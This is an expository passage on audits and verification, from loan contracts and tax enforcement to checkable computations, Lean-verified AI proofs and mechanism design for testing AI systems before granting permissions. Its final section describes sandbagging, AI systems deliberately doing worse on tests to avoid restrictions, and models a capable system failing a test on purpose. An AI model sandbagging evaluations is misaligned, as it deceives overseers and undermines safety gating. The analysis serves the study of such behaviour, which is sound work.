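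## Loans and tax returns: audits backed by payments and fines

The dean and the board could grant or refuse something, but they could not charge for it. A lender can make the amount a borrower pays depend on what the borrower reports, and a tax authority can also fine people who lie. In the basic problem, which economists call costly state verification, only one party sees its income, and the other can learn it only by paying for an audit.

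Townsend (1979) introduced the model in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* to explain why many financial contracts are simple. For example, closely held firms issue bonds that pay a fixed amount however well the firm does, and insurance policies leave small losses uncovered.

### Why unaudited reports carry the same repayment

Suppose a firm's income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the firm sees it. The lender can pay 5 for an audit that reveals the income, and it has to recover 30 on average after audit costs. For each income the firm might report, the contract states how much the firm pays and whether the lender audits.

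Suppose the contract required a repayment of 30 after a report of 60 and 45 after a report of 80, with no audit in either case. A firm with an income of 80 would report 60 and save 15. All unaudited reports must therefore lead to the same repayment, R.

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, show that the best contract is then ordinary debt. Attar and Campioni (2002), in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, set out the remaining steps of the argument:

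- An audited firm cannot owe more than R, because it would rather make an unaudited report and pay R. Auditing a firm that can afford R therefore brings the lender nothing, and it saves money by dropping the audit.
- The lender has to audit firms with less than R, because they cannot make the fixed repayment. If it let them off without an audit, every firm would claim to be one of them.
- When a firm defaults, the lender should take everything. The more it collects from defaulting firms, the lower it can set R, and a lower R means fewer audits.

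The audit in this model corresponds to bankruptcy proceedings. A firm either pays R and keeps the rest of its income, or defaults and loses all of it.

With a repayment of R, the lender audits with probability R/100. It collects R from firms that can afford it and the whole income from the others, so after audit costs it gets an average of

R − R²/200 − 5 × R/100 = 0.95R − R²/200

This equals 30 when R = 40. The firm then defaults 40% of the time, and audits cost 2 on average. The firm keeps 18 on average, compared with the 20 it would keep if the lender could see its income for free.

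If the lender took only half of a defaulting firm's income, it would have to raise the repayment to 60. It would then audit 60% of the time, at an average cost of 3. The firm would keep 17 on average, so the leniency would cost it more than it gained.

Larger loans are disproportionately expensive. To recover 40 on average instead of 30, the lender would have to set a repayment of about 63, and its average audit cost would rise from 2 to about 3.1. No repayment would let it recover more than about 45 on average. Gale and Hellwig find that a firm invests less than it would with full information whenever there is a chance of costly bankruptcy.

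Townsend's argument also suggests why outsiders often hold debt instead of shares. A share entitles its owner to part of the firm's income, so an outside shareholder has to verify every report. In the example, the lender would need a 70% share to cover the cost of auditing every report, and the firm would keep only 15.

The same model explains insurance deductibles. Here the party with private information is a household that may suffer a loss, and the fixed payment is its premium. The household files a claim only when its loss exceeds a certain size, and the insurer verifies the claim at a cost. Below that size, covering the loss is not worth the cost of verifying it.

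### Random audits and fines

So far, a given report has led either to an audit every time or to no audit. Townsend shows that random audits can do better. The threat of an audit deters lying as long as it outweighs what a liar could gain, and auditing every time is often a bigger threat than necessary.

Suppose a firm caught lying must pay what it owes and also suffers a penalty as bad for it as losing 60. The penalty, such as the prosecution of its owner, brings the lender nothing. The repayment can now fall to about 37.4. A firm that can afford this but reports an income of 0 saves 37.4 if it is not audited and loses 60 if it is, so a 39% chance of an audit is enough to deter it. A firm that reports 20 saves only 17.4, so a 23% chance is enough.

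The lender then audits about 8% of the time instead of 40%. The table compares the contracts, each of which gives the lender 30 on average.

| Contract | Fixed repayment | How often the lender audits | Average audit cost | What the firm keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% share of income | None | 100% | 5 | 15 |
| Debt, with half of a defaulting firm's income | 60 | 60% | 3 | 17 |
| Debt, with all of a defaulting firm's income | 40 | 40% | 2 | 18 |
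| Debt, with random audits and a penalty of 60 | 37.4 | 8% | 0.4 | 19.6 |

Larger penalties would allow still fewer audits. Townsend points out that if penalties could be as severe as needed, the audit rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png worked out the general features of the best random audits in 1989. In Attar and Campioni's summary, the agent is risk-averse and the principal can take all of a liar's income. If the agent keeps something at every income level, no report should be audited with certainty. Reports that carry the highest payment need no audit, and the chance of an audit rises as the payment falls. Payments can now differ between reports because a firm that understates its income to reduce its payment also faces a higher chance of losing everything.

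They also find that the principal should reward an agent whose report turns out to be true. Suppose a taxpayer who reports a certain income pays 20 and has a 10% chance of an audit. The authority could instead charge 22 if it does not audit and 2 if an audit confirms the report. An honest taxpayer still pays 20 on average, but a liar now pays 22 if not audited and gets no refund if audited. Honest taxpayers face a little extra risk, but the harm from a small risk is negligible.

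#### Penalties limited to the firm's income

A penalty deters a firm only if the firm has something to lose. Suppose the lender can take at most the firm's income. A firm that earns 41 and owes 40 keeps only 1 if it pays, but keeps all 41 if it reports 0 and isn't audited. To deter that lie, the lender would have to audit with a probability of about 98%. To make random audits work, the lender must let firms keep more than they would under plain debt.

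Boyd and Smith (1993), in *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts*, find that the best contract in this case often forgives part of the debt, sometimes even when the firm could repay in full. In their model, fitted to US data, the loss from using plain debt instead is only about 0.003% to 0.03% of the firm's initial assets. Even small costs of writing and enforcing the more complicated contract would outweigh that gain, which may be why lenders rarely use random audits even though they are better in theory.

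Audits can also be wrong. Duncan and Nolan (2019), in *Disputes, debt, and equity*, study a lender and a risk-averse entrepreneur who may disagree about the audited figure. An honest entrepreneur would sometimes have to pay a heavy fine, so the best contract limits penalties and avoids random audits. When audit results are only weakly related to true income, plain debt is again the best contract.

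### Whether the lender will carry out the audit

Under the best random rule every firm reports honestly, so once a report has arrived the lender, like the dean, would rather save the cost of checking it. In the example with a penalty of 60, auditing a firm that reports no income brings in at most 37.4, so the audit is worth its cost only if more than 13% of such reports are false.

Without commitment, therefore, some firms must lie often enough to make audits worthwhile. Hvide and Leite (2007), in *Optimal Debt Contracts under Costly Enforcement*, study lenders whose contracts cannot specify when they will audit. They find that debt is still the best contract, but lenders are sometimes lenient and some borrowers default even though they could pay.

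Plain debt depends less on the lender's promise if a firm in default hands over nothing until the lender acts. In the first example, a firm that cannot pay 40 has an average income of 20. The lender can spend 5 to collect that income and gain 15 on average, so it has a reason to act even when it knows the firm is honest. Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, find that plain debt is optimal when the parties have limited ability to commit to payments and enforcement, and that random contracts are optimal when they can commit fully.

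A tax authority cannot use this solution, because people who report low incomes have usually paid the tax due on what they reported. If they are honest, an audit brings in nothing more. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, suggests that the government hand its audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. The manager then has his own reasons to audit, and the government can do as well as if it could commit fully. It would do worse if it kept control of the audits and committed itself directly to the same totals.

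*Mediated audits* analyzes a different remedy, in which the agent reports to a mediator instead of the principal. The mediator picks a contract, partly at random, and the principal decides whether to audit without seeing the report. The less the principal knows about the report, the harder it is to identify the cases where an audit would be pointless.

### The Danish experiment

Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that a face-to-face tax audit in the United States costs $6,418 on average and an audit by mail $564. The tax agency conducted more than 80% of its audits in person in the 1990s, but by 2023 it handled about 85% by mail. Cheaper audits let the agency check more people, but an audit by mail depends more on the documents that the taxpayer chooses to send.

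Many incomes need no audit because an employer or a bank reports them directly to the tax authority, which economists call third-party reporting. The taxpayer can still declare a lower figure, but the authority can compare the two at almost no cost. Unlike the professor who could keep quiet about a rejection letter, the taxpayer cannot hide the evidence, because somebody else sends it.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference this makes in a field experiment in Denmark, with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and audited none of the others. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

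The audits found very little evasion on income that third parties had reported and a great deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. An earlier version of the study, *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, puts the evasion rates at 0.3% and 37%. The published article revised these figures, but the contrast remained.

Third parties reported 95% of all income. The earlier figures therefore imply that Danish taxpayers hid only about 2% of their income, and that nearly nine tenths of the hidden amount came from the 5% that nobody else reported. The overall rate was low more because little income was easy to hide than because people were generally reluctant to cheat.

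The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported. Letters that said an audit was certain had a larger effect than letters that said half of the recipients would face one. An audit in the first year also led people to report more self-reported income in the second. These responses fit the theory, since a threat can change only those reports where lying was worthwhile.

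Because the authority chose the recipients at random, the letters must have caused the difference in reporting. The evidence about third-party reporting is less direct, because the experiment didn't vary which incomes third parties reported. People with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. The audits also measured only the evasion that auditors could find, so the true evasion rate on self-reported income may have been higher.

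### Lies that move to other items

Third-party reports may cover only part of what determines a tax bill. A company pays tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. If the authority can verify revenue but not costs, a company that has to report more revenue can claim higher costs.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied firms in Ecuador that the tax authority had notified because their reported revenue did not match information from third parties. Most did not respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, and they matched the third-party figure if the notice stated it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every additional dollar of revenue, so the authority collected little extra tax.

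Suppose a company reported revenue of 60 and costs of 50, when its true revenue was 100. After a notice, it would correct its revenue to 100 but raise its reported costs to about 88.4. Its taxable profit would then rise from 10 to only 11.6, rather than to 50. As with the companies that bid for licences, a liar can respond to a check on one number by changing the other.

According to Carrillo and colleagues, third-party information achieves less when the authority cannot credibly enforce the law or when taxpayers can adjust other items. The many companies that ignored the notices may have doubted that anything would follow. If so, more third-party data would not change their minds unless the authority could also act on it.

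Taxpayers can also gain by reporting more income. In the United States, a tax credit for low earners with children rises with their earnings, up to a limit. *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2024) compares parents whose first child was born just before the end of the year with those whose child was born just after it. Only the first group could claim the credit for that year. Both groups had already done the year's work by then, so any difference in their reported earnings must come from how they filled in their returns.

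Parents who stood to gain from the credit reported more self-employment income. Those with no incentive to report more did not, and the payments that firms reported did not change. Some of the extra income may have been real earnings that the parents would otherwise have left out, and some may have been invented. The responses have grown as more people have learned about the incentives. Garin and colleagues conclude that changes in reporting are a major reason why self-employment trends differ between self-reported and third-party data.

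## A computation returned with a proof

Auditing a tax return means going through much the same records as preparing it, but other answers are far easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the factors from 8,051 takes longer, and for very large numbers the difference is enormous. A principal who delegates such a problem can ask for evidence along with the answer, so that the agent does most of the work of verification. In this section, the principal is a client who sends a computation to an agent with a larger computer.

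### Checking a matrix product

Suppose the client has two tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and wants their product AB. Each of the product's million entries takes 1,000 multiplications, so calculating it directly takes about a billion steps. The agent returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick check in 1977. The client draws a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about a million steps, and she does it three times, so a check takes about three million. If C is right, the two results always agree.

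If C is wrong, A(Br) and Cr differ at least half the time. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong. Changing only the jth number in r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in row i by exactly the size of that error. So whatever the other 999 numbers are, the gap is nonzero for at least one of the two values of the jth number. A wrong answer therefore passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and twenty checks with probability below one in a million. Twenty checks take 60 million steps, 6% of the number needed to multiply A and B.

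The client could instead spot-check C by recalculating one random entry. This would take only 1,000 steps, but if C had a single wrong entry, she would have a one in a million chance of picking it. Freivalds's check detects a single wrong entry half the time because each number in Cr combines a whole row of C.

The client must draw r after the agent has committed to C. If the agent knew r in advance, he could return a wrong matrix that passes the check for that r.

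Faster ways to multiply matrices narrow the gap between computing a product and checking it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an algorithm with exponent at most 9/4, so the number of steps for n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25 instead of n³. The number of steps in Freivalds's check grows as n², so for large enough matrices checking the product is still faster than computing it.

### Computing or guessing

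Suppose multiplying the matrices costs the client 10 and the agent 4, and each check costs the client 0.03. She pays the agent w if C passes all m checks and nothing otherwise. He earns w − 4 if he computes the product and at most w/2^m on average if he makes up an answer, so he prefers to compute when w is above 4/(1 − 1/2^m).

| Number of checks | Payment needed | Cost of the checks | Client's total cost |
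|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.03 | 8.03 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 0.06 | 5.39 |
| 7 | 4.03 | 0.21 | 4.24 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 4.60 |

With one check, the client has to pay double the agent's cost to deter guessing. More checks let her pay the agent less, and seven checks minimize her total cost. She can save more by drawing the numbers in r from a thousand values instead of two. A wrong answer then passes a check with probability at most 1/1,000, and a single check brings her total to about 4.03.

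This calculation assumes that the agent wants only the fee. Suppose instead that the agent is a competitor who would gain 1,000 if the client relied on a wrong product. With seven checks, he has up to one chance in 128 of getting a wrong answer through, so the attempt is worth up to about 7.8 to him on average, far more than he could earn honestly. With twenty checks, it is worth at most about 0.001. The client therefore needs many more checks against a saboteur than against an agent who only wants to avoid the work.

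### A proof for any computation

Freivalds's check works only for matrix products. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed a more general method, the interactive proof, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim by answering her random questions. The prover can always convince her of a true claim. If the claim is false, she rejects it with at least a fixed probability whatever the prover does, a property called soundness.

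Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, apply the idea to a client who hands work to an untrusted agent. Earlier research usually allowed an honest agent unlimited computing power, which a real contractor doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues require that an honest agent can produce the proof in a reasonable time, and that the client can check it in little more time than she needs to read the input.

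They rely on an older method, the sum-check protocol. Suppose a client wants to add up a formula's values over every setting of thirty on/off switches, which gives over a billion terms. A smaller case with two switches, a and b, shows how she can avoid doing the addition herself. The formula is 2ab + 3a + b, where each switch is 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the agent reports a total of 10.

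- The agent adds up over b only and leaves a open, which gives 8a + 1. The client checks that the values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 10, as 1 + 9 does.
- She picks a random number for a, say 5, and works out that 8a + 1 is then 41. The agent now has to show that the formula with a = 5 adds up to 41 over b.
- He sends 11b + 15. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are 15 and 26, which add up to 41.
- She picks a random number for b, say 7, which gives 92. She then puts a = 5 and b = 7 into the original formula herself and also gets 92.

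If the agent had reported 12, he would have had to send a false expression in the first step, because the true one adds up to 10. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false expression agrees with the true one for at most one value of a. If the client picks a at random from a million values, the chance that she picks that one is at most one in a million. Otherwise he has to defend another false number in the next step, and she calculates the last number herself. With thirty switches, she takes part in thirty short exchanges instead of adding up a billion terms, and a liar's chance of success is at most thirty in a million.

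Goldwasser and colleagues treat a computation as layers of additions and multiplications, each using the results of the layer below. The agent starts with a claim about the output. The sum-check protocol turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the input is left, which the client can check herself. Her work increases with the number of layers, so she saves the most work on computations that many machines could do side by side, and little on a long chain in which each step needs the previous one.

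They give the example of volunteer computing, in which a project such as SETI@home sends pieces of radio data to thousands of home computers to look for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A volunteer who reports a signal can point to it, but one who reports finding nothing has no such evidence. With an interactive proof, he could prove that the search program, run on the data he received, found nothing.

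Soundness does not depend on the prover's motives or computing power, so it also protects the project from sabotage. The dean's rules, by contrast, worked because every department wanted the post and feared losing it.

### Paying for the truth instead of proving it

A client who faces only self-interested agents can use a simpler method. *Rational Proofs* (Azar, 2012), the abstract of a talk, describes a proof system in which provers are rational rather than good or malicious. The verifier pays the prover a reward that depends on what he tells her and on her own random choices, designed so that he earns the most by telling the truth.

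Suppose an agent holds a database, and the client wants to know what fraction of its records have some property, such as belonging to a customer who has left. He reports a fraction q. She picks one record at random, sets b = 1 if it has the property and b = 0 if it doesn't, and pays him

1 − (q − b)²

If the true fraction is p, he earns on average

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on his report, and it is zero when q = p. If the true fraction is 0.3, he earns 0.79 on average by reporting honestly and 0.75 by reporting 0.5. Economists call this kind of payment a proper scoring rule.

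The client never finds out whether the answer is right, since a single record can't refute a report of 0.5. She trusts the report because of the agent's incentives. Someone who wanted to mislead her could do so at a cost of 0.04.

Small errors cost the agent very little because the penalty is the square of the error. If he reports 0.32 instead of 0.3, he loses 0.0004. For a count over all settings of thirty switches, a report that was off by one setting would cost him about a billionth of a billionth of the full payment. That is enough to motivate an exact report if he can compute for free, as in the early work on rational proofs, but any real cost of computing would outweigh it.

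#### What the data costs to read

Azar and Micali, in *Computational principal-agent problems*, study agents who have to pay to learn each piece of data. They prove that if the answer is a sum with one bounded term for each piece, the client can get the exact answer while reading only one piece herself. She sets the payment with a scoring rule and scales it up enough to make reading everything worthwhile for the agent.

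That number can be very large. Suppose there are 1,000 records, the agent pays 0.01 to read each one, and all fractions are equally likely beforehand. If the client multiplies the payment by 120, the agent earns slightly more by reading all the records than by reading none and reporting 1/2. But he earns much more by reading only 43 and estimating the rest. His report is then typically wrong by about 0.06. To make him read every record, she has to multiply the payment by about 60,000. She then pays about 50,000 on average for work that costs him 10.

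She can recover the excess by charging the agent a fee of nearly 50,000 to take part, as Azar and Micali suggest for agents who can bear any loss. But an honest agent who reports 0.3 would then lose about 19,400 whenever the sampled record had the property, which happens three times in ten.

Rare but complete audits would also keep the average payment low. The client could pay nothing 99 times in 100, and otherwise read every record and pay 1,000 if the report was right. This saves most of the checking, as random audits backed by a penalty do for a lender. Azar and Micali object that it works only if the client can carry out a complete audit. If the data comes from 100 experiments that would each take her a year, the agent will never be paid. A firm that sells access to its database would also have to reveal all of it to collect its fee.

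#### Why a second round helps

The single payment fails for some questions that are not sums. Suppose the client wants the product of two numbers x and y, each either 1 or −1, but reads only one of them. The product is 1 in the cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 in the cases (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Within each pair of cases, each number is 1 once and −1 once. So under any payment rule, the agent's total expected payment for reporting 1 is the same in both pairs, and so is his total for reporting −1. If reporting 1 pays more than reporting −1 in both cases where the product is 1, it must also pay more in at least one case where the product is −1.

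Azar and Micali extend this argument to products of any number of inputs. If the agent sends only one report, no payment rule can ensure an exact answer unless the client reads every input. For approximate answers, they prove the same limit only for payment rules that are concave in the report, such as the scoring rule above.

A second round avoids the problem, because the client can ask about an intermediate result. For example,

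xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The agent reports the product. The client picks one of the two squares at random, asks him for the number inside it, and then reads either x or y. She pays him once according to how well the product fits his answer, and again according to how well his answer fits the input she read.

The agent could misreport the number inside the square to make the product look better. The second payment needs a much larger weight than the first, so that he loses more than he gains from a large misreport. He can still gain from a small one, so the client gets an answer that is as close to the truth as she likes but not necessarily exact.

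Azar and Micali prove that this works for every continuous function. They use a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov that any such function can be written as a sum of terms, each of which depends on the inputs only through another sum. The client reads just one input, however many there are. They contrast their method with proofs that hold against malicious agents, which give much stronger guarantees but need very complicated protocols.

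### Markets where only price and speed are in doubt

Even when proofs rule out wrong answers, agents can misstate their costs or delay their work. *V3rified*, by Terzoglou, Gong and colleagues, studies markets where clients buy computations that they can verify efficiently, often for use on blockchains. Clients pay nothing for an invalid answer. Each client has a fixed budget and wants several agents to submit solutions, because a sole supplier could refuse requests, delay them or raise prices.

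A simple rule is to split the budget equally among everyone who submits a valid solution in time. With a budget of 1 and two agents whose costs are 0.1 and 0.9, the client could afford both if she knew their costs. But an equal share is 0.5, so the expensive agent stays out. Terzoglou and colleagues show that the equal split always attracts at least half as many agents as the budget could cover, and that no such posted rule can guarantee more. When the budget could cover many agents, a rule that pays slightly less for each later submission attracts about 63% of the number it could cover.

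Asking agents for their costs does not improve the guarantee of a half. Suppose the costs are 0.1 and 0.5, and the client hires both agents whenever their stated costs add up to no more than 1. The first agent could claim as much as 0.5 and still be hired, and the second could claim as much as 0.9. To make honesty their best choice, the client would have to pay them these amounts, which total 1.4.

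An auction does help the client get a fast solution. Terzoglou and colleagues show that no posted rule can guarantee both wide participation and speed, unless an agent's speed reveals his cost. Their auction guarantees both by reserving a place for a fast and expensive agent and paying each of the others the next-lowest stated cost.

### The statement proved and the statement wanted

A proof is evidence only for the statement it proves, which may differ from what the client wanted to know. In 2026 mathematicians encountered this problem in proofs written by AI and checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

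Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's last theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and an obvious way to write it in Lean is to state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake does no harm because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous because Lean will accept the proof.

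Sometimes the client would have to read a lot to know what a statement means. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and according to the Xena post, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. By the post's count, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with such code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

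An agent who writes both the statement and the proof can choose a statement that suits him. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter procedure for proof marketplaces and other high-risk settings. The client writes the statement herself, and a program called comparator runs the agent's code in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The manual also recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. The client can still make a mistake in her own statement.

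She may also want to know whether the written argument accompanying a Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the Lean proof shows only that the formal theorem is true. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. A teacher who accepted the Lean code as evidence for a student's written argument would have passed a wrong one.

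Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives, while the corresponding Lean estimate requires five. The researchers accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error. A client who plans to build on the paper's intermediate results still has to check them, but one who wants only the theorem does not.

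#### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Even a correct statement may not answer the client's practical question. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about solids with flat sides in any number of dimensions. In an ordinary cube, you can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in at most three steps. The conjecture was that for all such solids, the number of steps needed is at most a fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI disproved it on November 24, 2026.

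In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the disproof of the conjecture because it comes with a Lean proof, without having looked at the argument. The mathematical question is settled, but many researchers cared about it because of the simplex method, a standard way to find the best solution under linear constraints. The textbook version of the method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the solid defined by the constraints, so the disproof means that this version cannot always finish in polynomial time.

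Huiberts sees little practical relevance in the disproof. The smallest solid in the construction has a number of dimensions that is itself about ten billion billion digits long, according to an AI system Huiberts used. More importantly, real software shifts the constraints slightly instead of staying exactly on the corners, and Huiberts and coauthors had already shown that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. A company wondering whether its planning software might become too slow would learn almost nothing from the disproof.

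### Whether there was a better answer

A matrix product has only one right answer, so the agent has no better one to hide. Other problems have many valid answers, some better than others. A proof that a delivery route meets its deadlines does not rule out that the agent knew a shorter route. This problem of hidden options remains even under free verification, so making the proof easier to check does not solve it.

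The client can sometimes include optimality in the statement to be proved. Suppose a factory earns 3 on each unit of one product and 2 on each unit of another. It can make at most 4 units in total and at most 3 of the first product. The agent proposes 3 units of the first and 1 of the second, for a profit of 11. To prove that no plan earns more, he can double the limit on total output and add the limit on the first product. Twice the total output is at most 8, and the output of the first product is at most 3. Their sum equals the profit, so the profit cannot exceed 11. Every linear program that has an optimal solution has a proof of this kind.

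This works because the client knows the constraints, so the agent can prove something about every possible plan. In the two-project example, a proof of the proposed project's x lets the principal verify x for free, which gives the same 0.600 as before, but the proof cannot show that the agent has reported every project he found.

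## An AI system tested before it is given permissions

An AI system that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can solve it, but one that fails may be unable to solve it or may be holding back. Like a proof of a project's value, a test does not show what the agent has kept back.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a principal, called the designer, who decides what an AI system may do. She does not know the system's preferences or abilities, but she can test it before she sets its permissions.

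A system that wants access has a reason to underperform on a test if a lower score brings more of it. Researchers call this sandbagging. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies under which systems with more dangerous abilities need stronger safeguards before release. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems deliberately did worse after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

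### Who can pass for whom

A system's type consists of the actions it can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the world, and the quality of the information it receives before acting. Type A can pass for type B if A can pass every test that B can. This holds, for example, if A can do everything B can do and receives information at least as good.

A strong system can therefore appear weak, but not the reverse, so passing a test sets a minimum for the system's ability, while failing one does not set a maximum. Multiple-choice tests are a partial exception, since *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring significantly below chance requires knowing the right answers.

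The nested range condition holds here, as it did for the hiring committee's certificates, so the designer can rely on a revelation principle.

### Honesty and obedience

The dean in earlier sections listened to claims and then made the decision herself. An AI system acts as well as making claims, and it may learn something relevant after the designer has set the rules. In the model, the system first reports its type. The designer's rule then recommends a plan, which states what the system should do for each thing it might learn. Finally, the system learns its private information and chooses an action. The designer can forbid an action or attach a reward to it.

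Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the designer can achieve an outcome with some mechanism, she can also achieve it with one in which the system does best by reporting its type honestly and following the recommended plan. This mechanism has to deter the system from combining a false report with a departure from the plan. For example, a strong system could claim to be weak, receive the permissions meant for a weak one, and use them to do something a weak system could not.

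The proof follows the one in the opening section. The new step is that a system of type A that reports B and then departs from the plan could have done the same in the original mechanism, because A can send every message that B can. The result guarantees that honest and obedient behavior is an equilibrium, but there may be others.

### Two systems and one test

Suppose an AI system repairs faults in a firm's software. The right size for a repair is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The system sees the right size but prefers a repair that is larger by b, its bias. Its ability c is the largest repair it can make. The designer can cap the size of repairs, and her loss is the square of the gap between the actual and the right size.

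This is the recruiter's salary decision from the opening section, with a limit on what the agent can do. If she knew the system's type, she would set a cap of 1 − b, which has no effect on a system with ability below that cap.

Suppose a weak system has an ability of 0.8 and a strong one has an ability of 1. The designer is equally likely to face either, and she has a test that only the strong system can pass. One system has a bias of 0.1 and the other has a bias of 0.4.

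Suppose first that the strong system has the smaller bias. The designer would like to cap it at 0.9 and the weak system at 0.6. She can do so by promising a cap of 0.9 to a system that passes the test and 0.6 to one that fails. The strong system passes because it prefers the higher cap. The weak system also prefers the higher cap but cannot pass, so the designer does as well as if she knew which system she had.

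Now suppose the strong system has the larger bias. The designer would like to cap it at 0.6 and let the weak system make repairs up to 0.8, the limit of its ability. If she promises these caps, the strong system will fail the test on purpose, because raising its cap from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces its average loss from 0.171 to 0.072.

To prevent this, the cap after a pass must be at least as high as the cap after a fail. She wants the opposite, so the best she can do is to set the same cap for both. Raising a cap of k slightly improves her payoff from a system with bias b at a rate of (1 − k)² − b². At the best common cap, the rates for the two systems cancel:

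(1 − k)² = ½(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.085

This gives k ≈ 0.708. The table shows the designer's average loss in each case.

| | Strong system has the smaller bias | Strong system has the larger bias |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the type | 0.0417 | 0.0423 |
| She sets the best caps based on the test | 0.0417 | 0.0468 |
| She sets one cap without a test | 0.0468 | 0.0468 |
| She uses no system and makes every repair 1/2 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

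Bergemann and colleagues prove the same pattern for a continuous range of abilities. Testing gives the designer her full-information payoff if bias never rises with ability, but no more than she would get from a single cap for all abilities if bias never falls with ability.

Bias may also be highest at middling ability. Suppose three systems are equally likely, with abilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and biases of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The designer should cap the first two at 0.708, because the second can imitate the first. She should cap the third at 0.9, because it can pass a test that the second cannot.

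### Rewards for passing

The test is useless in the second case only because the designer can offer only permissions. The strong system's loss is about 0.099 higher if it passes the test and accepts a cap of 0.6 than if it fails and gets 0.8. If the designer could add a reward for passing worth 0.1 on the system's scale, it would pass. The weak system could not claim the reward, so the designer would get her full-information payoff.

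Bergemann and colleagues show that rewards can always secure honest reports when the possible lies don't form a circle, such as A passing for B and B passing for A. With a circle, rewards can fail. If A gains 3 by passing for B, and B loses 2 by passing for A, any reward large enough to keep A honest would tempt B to lie. There are no circles if only strong systems can pass for weak ones.

Rewards could even remove the effect of the bias. If the designer imposed a penalty of 0.8 per unit of repair size, the system with a bias of 0.4 would choose exactly the right size, provided it was able to.

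In training, a reward is a number that the designer assigns, so she may be able to raise it without giving anything up. A firm that deploys a finished system may have no reward that affects the system's behavior and may be able to control only the system's permissions. The pessimistic result for strong systems with a larger bias is therefore most relevant after training.

### When no test reveals the bias

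Suppose now that both systems can do everything and differ only in their bias, which is 0.1 or 0.4. Either can pass for the other, so each will claim whichever bias brings the higher cap. Under a condition that holds here, Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer cannot do better than a single cap of

1 − √(m² + s²)

where m is the average bias and s² its variance. With m = 0.25 and s = 0.15, this is again 0.708. If she knew that the bias was 0.25, she would allow 0.75. Her uncertainty about the bias therefore tightens the cap in the same way as a larger bias would.

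More uncertainty about the bias can also reduce the designer's loss. If the bias is certain to be 0.4, her loss is 0.0747. If it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, her loss is only 0.0726, because the cap limits the more biased system and leaves the other some useful freedom. Bergemann and colleagues define interpretability by the variance of the bias, with a lower variance meaning a more interpretable system, and conclude that greater interpretability can be harmful. But they are comparing systems from different training methods, and learning more about one system still helps. If the designer learned whether its bias was 0.3 or 0.5, her average loss would fall from 0.0726 to 0.0687.

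### Tests that a liar sometimes passes

So far, each system has either always passed a test it tried to pass or never passed it. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, let each type pass with some probability if it tries. Any type can fail on purpose, and the principal sees only the result. They cite Roger Myerson's example that a good pianist can play badly but a bad one cannot play well.

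They prove that the principal needs to consider only mechanisms in which the agent reports honestly and tries his best. Instead of telling him not to try, she could get the same result by telling him to try and treating a pass as a fail.

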